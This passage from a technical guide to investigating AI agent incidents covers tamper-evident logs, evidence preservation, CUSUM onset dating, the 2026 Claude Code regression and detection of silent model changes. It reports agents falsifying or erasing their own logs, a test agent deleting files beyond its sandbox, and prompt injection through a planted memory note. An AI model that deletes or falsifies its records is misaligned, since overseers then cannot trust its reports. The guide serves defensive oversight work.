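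The recorder can sign each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. But the retailer holds the private key, so it could alter the log and sign a new root. To rule that out, it has to record each root somewhere it can't make changes later. It could email the root to an outside auditor, have a timestamping authority sign it, or add it to a public append-only log. It could also use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

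*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares these options and considers a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. A timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if two companies already agree on an auditor. The blockchain is worth its cost when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

### Unaltered, complete and true

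A log is reliable only if nobody has altered its records, none is missing, and each was true when the recorder wrote it. A hash chain with published digests establishes only that nobody has altered the records since publication.

Chaining the records helps reveal deletions, because removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. But if the refund tool pays out $140 and the recorder never receives the event, the chain continues unbroken from the previous refund to the next. Staff need an independent count to notice the omission. For example, if the payment company's ledger lists one more refund for 17 September than the log does, the log is missing a record.

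Hashing doesn't show that a record is true. Note 412 has a valid hash, which proves that the harness stored exactly those words, but its claim is false. An agent can also falsify its own records as it works. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found spoofing in 7 percent of the transcripts it examined in that case. Hashes would only have preserved the false versions.

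### A recorder the agent cannot reach

*When the AI lies to its own logs*, an article on forensic practice, warns that if an agent can write to its own log, an attacker can plant an instruction in its input that makes it suppress or falsify records. An agent might also do this without an attacker. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes erasing evidence among the deceptive behaviors it considers when scoring agent incidents.

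Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Even so, Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record and display it as critical to security. For example, a log viewer that runs code embedded in a transcript could show an investigator something other than what the log contains.

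The harness can send each record immediately to a separate log server, through an account that can add records but not change or delete them. The agent's tools run under a different account with no access to that server. The current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends constantly moving logs to a small number of servers so that staff can compare them. A copy on another server would also have survived the deletion of MJ Rathbun's virtual machine.

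The operator has to test this separation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that keeps its ledger outside the area where the agent can write. The sandbox that enforced this boundary blocked writes outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. In one test, the agent deleted a decoy file on another drive without an error message. It could have deleted a log stored there too, even though it couldn't have edited it.

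### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined hash chains, Merkle trees and published digests in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. The recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and saves one event per action. Each event has eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks on it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources in the model's context
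- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The recorder writes these fields in a fixed binary format, so the same event always produces the same hash. It adds the event to a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and publishes a digest on a blockchain. Each digest also depends on the one before:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function, *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the published digest. Deleting a whole batch therefore breaks the sequence. The events themselves never go on the blockchain.

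To test the design, the researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two events. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version of the system detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 | 10 | 10 |
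| A second, consistent version of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event. Merkle trees caught those changes, but only because 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so the last event always belonged to a finished batch. Events in an unfinished batch would still be exposed. An intruder who altered one event and recomputed all the later hashes would produce a second consistent version of the record, and only the published digests revealed this kind of tampering.

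The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Finishing a batch took about 30 milliseconds because the software had to sign a blockchain transaction. Publishing digests for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

If each of the refund agent's 300 daily sessions produces five events, $2.30 would cover just over two months of digests. But a batch of 100 events would take more than an hour and a half to fill, which gives an intruder time to rewrite it before its digest is published. Publishing a digest every five minutes instead would cost about 66 cents a day.

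Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a keyword search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so real investigations may benefit less.

The recorder misses some of the evidence needed to explain a change in behavior. It is designed to omit the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to store it. The retailer would need another log to keep the sentence in which the refund agent called the lamp refund pre-approved. The recorder also misses any action that bypasses it, and an intruder who takes over the machine can feed it false events. If the operator loses the stored events, the published digests prove only that a log existed. An operator could also delay publication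 on purpose, so someone outside the organization has to check that digests appear on schedule.

Erasing one customer's data is also awkward, because the recorder derives each event's encryption key from its batch's key. After staff destroy an event key, anyone with the batch key can recreate it.

### Records lost under load

Jing's measurements show that a log can lose records even when no one attacks it. In the system Jing measured, a planner proposes actions, a gate approves or refuses them, an executor runs them and an auditor reviews the ledger. The ledger recorded every approval, execution, receipt and closing entry when actions ran one at a time, but it lost records when several processes wrote to it at once.

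| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 broken lines in the file. Jing fixed the problem by making each process lock the file, write the record in one operation and wait until the data reached the disk. The test then lost no records in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay matters little for a refund agent, which spends seconds waiting for the model.

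The program that read the ledger silently skipped malformed lines, so an investigator could have received an incomplete history without warning. Jing recommends a separate health check that counts those lines. A hash chain built only from the records that reached the file would not reveal the loss either. Agent Flight Recorder avoids competing writes by passing all events through a single writer. The retailer could also number each event before sending it to the log server, so a gap in the numbers would reveal a record lost in transit.

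Jing's ledger also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds, which a redesign cut to 228. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches that size in a month or two.

### What disappears first

After an alarm, examiners copy the shortest-lived evidence first. Nelson and colleagues explain that techniques now vary too much for one fixed guide. NIST's *Incident Response* page lists separate, more detailed guidance on evidence preservation, cloud forensics and chain of custody. NIST's older manual, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), predates language-model agents by many years. The table adapts the shortest-lived-first principle to an agent.

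| Evidence | When it disappears | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Working context of open sessions | When the session ends or the harness compacts it, often within minutes | Export it from the harness or save the computer's working memory (RAM) |
| Running containers | At the next restart, often within hours | Pause them, save the RAM, then copy the files |
| The agent's memory | With each edit or cleanup; the refund agent adds about ten entries a day | Copy the notes, the journal and the search index |
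| Tool servers' logs and versions | Whenever their operators choose | Save the installed packages and descriptions; ask the operators for logs |
| The model provider's logs | Often after 30 days | Ask the provider to preserve them |
| The model version | When the provider retires it | Save its responses to a set of recorded calls |

A container is an isolated environment where a program runs with its own files. Stopping a container erases its RAM, which may hold the only copy of the working context, and deleting it erases its files as well. Pausing the container keeps both the RAM and the files. A snapshot of a cloud server's disk usually does not include the RAM.

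Logs that seem safe may also be close to deletion. *When the AI lies to its own logs* puts the usual retention period for the relevant data at seven to thirty days in many deployments, so the data can be deleted while lawyers are still deciding what to collect.

Staff should save everything in the table before deciding what kind of incident they have. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted on its own, was used as someone's tool, or was attacked. If the retailer's staff assumed an attack and saved only the emails, they could lose the evidence about the new model.

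### Stopping the agent or learning more

An agent that keeps running can overwrite the evidence. Sessions end, compaction replaces older text, and log files with a size limit drop their oldest entries. A cleanup job might merge note 412 with twenty others. Even asking the agent about the refunds is risky, because the harness may save notes from that new session to the agent's memory. Someone who later reads "refunds above $100 are under review" there would have to work out whether the note was written before or after the alarm.

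Stopping the agent also means staff can no longer watch what it does. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing a quick recovery against the benefits of observing an attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Some organizations redirect an attacker to a sandbox and gather evidence there. Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can let the attacker reach other systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first.

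The case for stopping the refund agent is strong. Staff already have records of about 5,400 sessions since the planted email arrived. Another day of operation would add 300, or less than 6 percent, and some of those sessions could lead to more improper refunds. Staff can learn more by running a copy of the paused agent in a sandbox with a fake refund tool.

Watching the live agent makes more sense when the existing logs are poor, the attacker is still active and each further session can do little harm. Even then, staff can first prevent the agent from doing serious damage. The payment company could reject any refund above $100 that lacks staff approval. An attacker might notice the rejections, but that usually does less harm than losing the money.

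### Chain of custody and clock alignment

A chain of custody is a record of who has held each piece of evidence since its collection and what they did with it. For a copy of the agent's memory journal, the first entry would list who made the copy, the source system, the time, the copy's hash and its storage location. Staff work only on a duplicate of that first copy and add an entry whenever someone opens or moves the first copy.

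A hash computed on 20 September can show only that the copy has not changed since then. To check whether the records changed in the weeks before the alarm, staff depend on the hash chain and the digests the retailer published at the time.

Nelson and colleagues accept that many incidents do not need formal custody procedures, since most malware infections never lead to a prosecution. They still count the collected data as evidence and recommend that investigators record their own actions. At the retailer, this record would help distinguish staff searches of the live memory from the agent's own. The guide also mentions the cost of keeping the hardware and software needed to read the data later. For an agent, that software includes the version of the harness that can load a saved session.

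Investigators also have to compare times from different systems. Suppose the harness's clock is two minutes slow, so the harness logs a refund the agent issued at 11:20:10 as 11:18:10. If an employee edited the tool description at 11:19:00 by an accurate clock, the edit will seem to follow the refund, and investigators will wrongly rule it out as a cause.

Staff should measure and record how far each clock is from a reliable reference before resetting it, because resetting it first would destroy that information. Clocks drift, so the difference on 20 September may not apply to 2 September. Every refund appears in both the agent's log and the payment company's ledger, so staff can estimate the difference on any day by comparing matching entries, allowing for a short network delay. A published digest also helps check dates, because the records used to compute it must have existed by the time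 it was published.

### Access to retired models

The model version lasts longest of the items in the table, but it can still be gone before an investigation ends. METR's *Updates* page lists a proposal dated 28 July 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency, such as cheating on tests, that may also appear in other situations.

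The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would examine how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedy would work.

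To investigate, the researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. The developer could investigate further by retraining the model without parts of its training data and measuring how its behavior changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

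*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that a laboratory should reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but should not certify its own account as final. For example, what looks like evasion by a model can turn out to be a logging fault.

Most of this access requires the developer's cooperation. The retailer can't search its provider's training data, but it can preserve transcripts, interview its own staff and ask how long the August model will remain available. The model could be retired before a months-long investigation ends, so the retailer should run a set of recorded calls on both versions now and save several responses to each. Those responses will still show how the August version handled the chosen calls after it is retired, but nobody will be able to test it on new ones.

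### The refund agent's first hour on 20 September

1. Minutes 0 to 5: Appoint one person to lead. Open a logbook in UTC and write down who noticed the refunds, when and how. Have the payment company block refunds above $100 that lack staff approval.
2. Minutes 5 to 10: Send new customers to staff. Pause the agent's containers without stopping them. Suspend memory cleanup and automatic log deletion. Do not question the agent, delete notes or restore the old tool description.
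3. Minutes 10 to 20: Save the containers' RAM, including the working context of any open session, and then copy their files.
4. Minutes 20 to 25: Copy the whole memory, its journal and its search index. Nobody knows yet that note 412 matters, so copy old notes as well as recent ones.
5. Minutes 25 to 35: Copy every surviving trajectory log and run manifest. Check the hash chain against the published digests, look for gaps in the event numbers and count malformed lines.
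6. Minutes 35 to 40: Save the harness, the instructions, the settings, the tool code and both versions of the refund tool's description.
7. Minutes 40 to 50: Ask the model provider to preserve its copies of the agent's calls. Ask when the August model will retire. Request logs from the payment company and the operators of any outside tools.
8. Minutes 50 to 55: Compare the clocks of the harness, the log server and the version-control system with a reference clock, and record the differences.
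9. Minutes 55 to 60: Hash every copy and complete its custody entry. Put one set in write-once storage, and send the list of hashes to someone outside the team.

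## Finding the date when behavior changed

Once the evidence is safe, the retailer's staff can look for the onset date, when the refunds themselves changed. The run manifests show two possible causes, the new model of 9 September and the edited tool description of 12 September, and the memory journal shows a third, the note of 2 September. The onset date is harder to establish because the agent issued some over-limit refunds even when nothing was wrong, so one bad day could be chance.

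### Choosing a measure

A good measure counts one kind of action, and two people reading the same log should get the same count. The retailer's staff measure the share of sessions in which the agent refunds more than $100 without staff approval. This share was 2 percent in August, or about 6 of the 300 daily sessions, and 5 percent by mid-September, or about 15. Staff can check every case against the payment company's ledger and the approval file, because the agent can't write to either.

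The wording of the agent's replies would be a poor measure because it varies too much. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same prompts. The share of distinct outputs reached 100 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and was as low as 9 percent at temperature 0. Outcomes such as "paid", "refused" or "sent to staff" are steadier, and they are what the retailer cares about.

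### A cumulative-sum test, step by step

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence until the total is too large to be chance. It dates from 1954 and was first used in factories, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgeons' complication rates. The scoring below follows *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024).

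1. Choose the normal rate, *θ*₀ = 0.02, and the raised rate to look for, *θ*₁ = 0.05.
2. Score each session. One with an over-limit refund scores ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) = +0.9163. Any other session scores ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀)) = −0.03109.
3. Add up the scores for the day.
4. Add the day's score to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long good spell cannot hide a later problem.
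5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit, here 5.

| Date | Over-limit refunds in 300 sessions | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | 7 | −2.70 | 0 |
| 6 September | 5 | −4.59 | 0 |
| 7 September | 6 | −3.64 | 0 |
| 8 September | 8 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 9 September | 14 | +3.94 | 3.94 |
| 10 September | 16 | +5.83 | 9.77 |
| 11 September | 13 | +2.99 | 12.76 |
| 12 September | 15 | +4.88 | 17.64 |

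The total passes 5 on 10 September, so a retailer running this test every night would have had an alarm ten days before staff noticed the problem. The onset date differs from the alarm date. Cordier and colleagues mark the abnormal period from the last zero to the alarm. The last zero here is on 8 September, so the best estimate of onset is 9 September.

The limit controls how often the test raises a false alarm. With scores of this kind, a limit of *h* gives an average of at least *e*ʰ days between false alarms, which is 148 days for a limit of 5. A limit of 7 would raise that minimum to about three years, and the alarm date for these counts would be the same. Smaller changes would take longer to reach the higher limit.

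This guarantee assumes that sessions are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that a deployed model's interactions usually are not, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed results back into later prompts. For example, customers who discover that a certain phrase gets a refund may tell their friends. Refunds then cluster, and false alarms are more frequent than the formula predicts.

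### Reporting a range of dates

A single date looks more certain than it is. The daily scores also show how well other dates fit, because each score is the logarithm of how probable that day's count is at the raised rate divided by how probable it is at the normal rate. Moving the onset back to 8 September assumes the raised rate produced that day's count, which lowers the total score by 1.75 and makes the data about 6 times less likely. Moving it forward to 10 September removes the 3.94 that 9 September added to the total and makes the data about 51 times less likely.

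If staff had no reason beforehand to favor any day, these ratios imply a probability of 83 percent for 9 September, 15 percent for 8 September, and about 2 percent for all other days combined. Staff should report an onset on 8 or 9 September, more probably the 9th. An onset on 12 September is about 350,000 times less likely than one on 9 September, so the edited tool description did not start the rise.

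The dates rule out the edit as the start of the problem, but the edit could still have made it slightly worse later. Telling a rate of 5 percent from one of 6 percent takes about 8,200 sessions on each side of the edit, and only 900 sessions fall between the model update and the edit.

These probabilities treat both rates as known, although staff estimated the second from the same data. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, give a method that needs only the earlier rate and works with any alarm. It tests every date up to the alarm as a possible onset and keeps those it cannot reject. The resulting set contains the true date with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, provided the alarm was not false. They prove that this condition is unavoidable for any detector certain to raise a false alarm eventually, such as CUSUM, because no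 date before a false alarm is correct.

### How many sessions it takes

Before looking for a change, staff should work out whether they have enough sessions to see one. To compare a rate *p*₁ before a date with a rate *p*₂ after it, the usual approximation for the number of sessions needed on each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, the chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

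| Sessions compared | Rate before and after | Sessions needed on each side | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% and 5% | 585 | 2 days |
| Only those that read note 412 | 2% and 40% | 14 | 14 hours |
| All, if only a tenth had the new model | 2% and 2.3% | 36,700 | 4 months |

The second row shows the value of recording memory reads. About 8 percent of sessions, or 24 a day, read note 412. Their refund rate jumps from 2 percent to 40 percent while the rate in other sessions stays near 2 percent, so combining the two groups hides most of the jump. The estimate of 14 sessions is rough because, at a 2 percent rate, that many sessions would contain only 0.28 refunds on average. An exact test needs about 18 sessions, still less than a day's worth.

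This group also narrows the range of dates. On 8 September, 1 of its 24 sessions led to an over-limit refund. The next day, 9 did. The count for 8 September is about 4,000 times less likely under a raised rate of 40 percent than under the normal rate. Staff can therefore date the onset to 9 September, the day of the model update. By then, agents running the August model had been reading the note for about six days without issuing more over-limit refunds than usual. Staff need replay to determine whether the new model, the note or the combination caused the rise.

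Searching for a group like this can produce false findings. The agent's memory contains about 500 notes, and if staff test each one at the 5 percent level, about 25 will seem to matter by chance. Testing at the 0.01 percent level lowers the expected number of false findings to 0.05. At that level, the comparison for note 412 needs about 40 sessions on each side, which is less than two days' worth.

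The last row of the table describes a staged rollout. If only a tenth of sessions had used the new model, the overall rate would have risen to 2.3 percent, and the problem could have lasted all autumn without showing up in the daily totals. Staff could detect the problem much sooner by comparing the two versions directly. They would need about 430 sessions on the new model, which would take two weeks at 30 a day.

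A change often affects only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at their peak in 2025, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### False alarms from a changed mix of users

A change in the mix of requests can also set off the CUSUM alarm. Suppose a fifth of sessions normally include a request for more than $100, and the agent pays a tenth of those without approval, which gives the usual rate of 2 percent. If half of all sessions include such a request after a furniture sale, the rate rises to 5 percent and sets off the same alarm.

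Hospitals have this problem when a surgeon starts to take sicker patients. They solve it by giving each case its own expected probability of a bad outcome, *p*, and testing whether the odds of a bad outcome have risen by some factor *R*. A case with a bad outcome scores ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)), and any other case scores ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)).

For the refund agent, *p* is 0.1 when a customer asks for more than $100 and zero otherwise. A rise from 10 to 25 percent triples the odds, so *R* is 3. Each over-limit refund scores +0.916, each large request that the agent handles correctly scores −0.182, and each small request scores zero. A day during the furniture sale, with 150 large requests and 15 over-limit refunds, scores −10.9 and raises no alarm. A day with the usual 60 large requests and the same 15 over-limit refunds scores +5.5, which is enough to raise an alarm by itself. According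 to its log, the retailer received about 60 large requests a day both before and after 9 September, so a change in the mix of requests does not explain the rise.

Adjusting the scores does not fully solve the problem, because the alarm limit is also based on a particular mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calculated false alarms for more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data. In some, a change in the patients' risk scores almost doubled the expected number of false alarms even though the chart adjusted for risk. The retailer should recalculate its limit when its customers or products change substantially.

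### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had canceled their subscriptions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in late April, traced the complaints to three changes. All three also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but none affected Claude's API.

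| Change | In force | Models | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those that received the new system prompt |

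Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default.

The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

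The instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy.

Internal tests missed these problems, and the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and it passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It had also tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and seen no drop in any evaluation it ran.

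Anthropic found the effect of that instruction through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each one does. This time it used a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in the release of 20 April. It did not publish the size of the evaluation, but a drop this small is easy to miss. By the formula above, detecting a fall in the agent's success rate from 70 to 67 percent, for example, takes about 3,800 attempts with each version of the prompt. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

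The dates also show why the complaints were confusing. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the bug was fixed. Each affected different sessions, so quality seemed to decline broadly and inconsistently. A test that looks for a single shift in the combined data would fit this pattern poorly. Separate series for sessions at medium effort, sessions resumed after an hour and sessions with the new prompt would each have had a clear start and end. Anthropic could plot those series only if it had recorded the effort setting, idle time and prompt version for each session.

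Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

Three weeks before Anthropic's account, a customer tried to date the decline from her team's logs. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a report on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026) credits the data analysis to her collaborator Ben Vanik. He posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and notes that Claude wrote it from his data. The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

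The main measure is how many times the agent read a file per edit. An agent that edits without reading tends to break the surrounding code.

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The analysis also estimates how much the model reasoned before it acted. From early March, Claude Code no longer showed the reasoning text, but each block of reasoning still had a signature. In 7,146 earlier blocks, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the text. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February.

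Anthropic's account confirms that Claude Code got worse during this period and that less reasoning was one of the causes. The cut in reasoning effort on 4 March and the bug of 26 March both fall within the dates Laurenzo's report covers. But Anthropic's account does not confirm her team's onset date. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three changes, so none of them can have caused that fall.

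Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, suggested another possible cause in his reply to Laurenzo. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, he pointed to Opus 4.6, which launched on 9 February with a feature that let the model decide how long to reason. He later acknowledged that the model reasoned too little on some turns. The date fits the logs well, but Anthropic did not list this feature among the causes in its account. Laurenzo also replied that her team had tried various effort settings and none had removed the problem.

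Anthropic also rejected the report's central claim, that the decline was linked to hiding the reasoning text. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, called hiding the text "a UI-only change" with no effect on the reasoning itself. The report's figures partly support him, since most of the estimated fall in reasoning came before the text began to disappear.

The February onset also has weaknesses. Claude had deleted most of Vanik's January logs, so the "good" period is just two weeks long. Its percentages imply about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period. Reads per edit had also dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, within the period the report treats as normal. The work changed too, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. A different mix of tasks could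 change how often an agent needs to read before it edits.

The report's count of excuses and early stops is also weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik wrote the script that caught them in response to that behavior, and added phrases as incidents occurred. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may be partly because nobody was counting. The February decline may well be real, but we can't tell from these logs whether the agent changed or its work did. Running the same set of coding tasks every week would have avoided this problem.

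### Detecting model changes from outside

A customer can apply the same idea to a provider's model by sending it fixed prompts on a schedule and testing whether the responses have changed. In an early example from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that they also asked the same version twice and got different answers 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. A difference between versions means little unless it is larger than these rates. The versions had different names, so the study did not detect a silent change. Model Equality Testing, from 2024, can detect one by comparing many responses to 25 prompts, but running it every hour is expensive.

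Cheaper methods look at a single token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and some providers return the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. The probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from successive 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes; two declined to give details and two did not reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, the method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing, but only 23 percent of the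 endpoints the researchers could reach returned probabilities.

Their 2026 method needs only the model's ordinary output. It searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears. Each check runs five such prompts three times each. If the ties are even and the model has not changed, the probability of getting the same token all three times is 1 in 4 for one prompt and about 1 in 1,000 for all five.

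Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model on 29 January. This match shows that the method detected a real change. The causes of the other seven are unconfirmed.

A dated model name offers some protection against unannounced changes. The 2025 study found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December of that year. But *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same snapshot as an evaluator in an experiment on adapting agents and got different results a month apart. The average score for its main effect was 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, but the score was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible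 explanation. OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and a fault in the test software could also have produced the zeros.

A staged rollout is harder to detect from outside, just as it is in the refund data. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that when a provider replaces the model on only some requests, the resulting mixture is hard to tell from the original. It also recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a provider could recognize obvious tests and send them to the original model.

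Test settings also matter. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions about self-interest and harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer who tests at high reasoning effort but runs the agent at low effort could miss a change that affects every real session.

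All of these methods test the model alone. The three Claude Code changes left the API untouched, so a customer who sent test prompts to it would have found nothing wrong. To catch such changes, the retailer also has to send fixed requests through the whole agent, with its instructions, memory and tools, and a fake refund tool in place of the real one. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple statistic for comparing versions *t* and *t* + 1:

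*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as asking staff or paying. *D* is the share of test requests whose outcome changes. Suppose 3 percent of outcomes differ when staff run the August version twice, and 9 percent differ between the August and September versions. The extra 6 points suggest a real change, and staff can read the requests whose outcomes differ to see whether it is an improvement. *D* misses changes within an outcome. Refunding $14 instead of the correct $140 still counts as paying, so staff should compare amounts as well.

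### Drift in long-running agents

Some changes have no starting date because they build up as the agent runs. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes behavior that worsens gradually over repeated interactions, with drift detectable after a median of 73 interactions and a faster decline later. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

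The rule-breaking that Chen measured after compaction depends on how long a session has run, so its date differs between sessions. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. But that name is an alias, so the cause may be another silent update rather than long use.

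To tell the two apart, investigators can plot the measure against session age or memory size as well as date. If the agent worsens at the same age in every session, regardless of the date, the cause is probably something that accumulates. If old and new sessions worsen on the same day, something changed that day. The refund agent's sessions are too short for its behavior to degrade within them, and its memory grew by only about ten notes a day, which would not produce a jump on 9 September.

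CUSUM is poor at dating slow drift. With the refund agent's settings, the running total tends to rise only when the rate is above 3.3 percent. If the rate had risen from 2 percent by a tenth of a point a day, it would have taken 13 days to reach that level, and the last zero would probably have come well after the drift began. For a gradual rise, staff should fit a slope to the daily rates and report a range of dates for when the rise began. That range will usually be much wider than the one for a sudden jump.

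## Tracing the change back to what entered the agent

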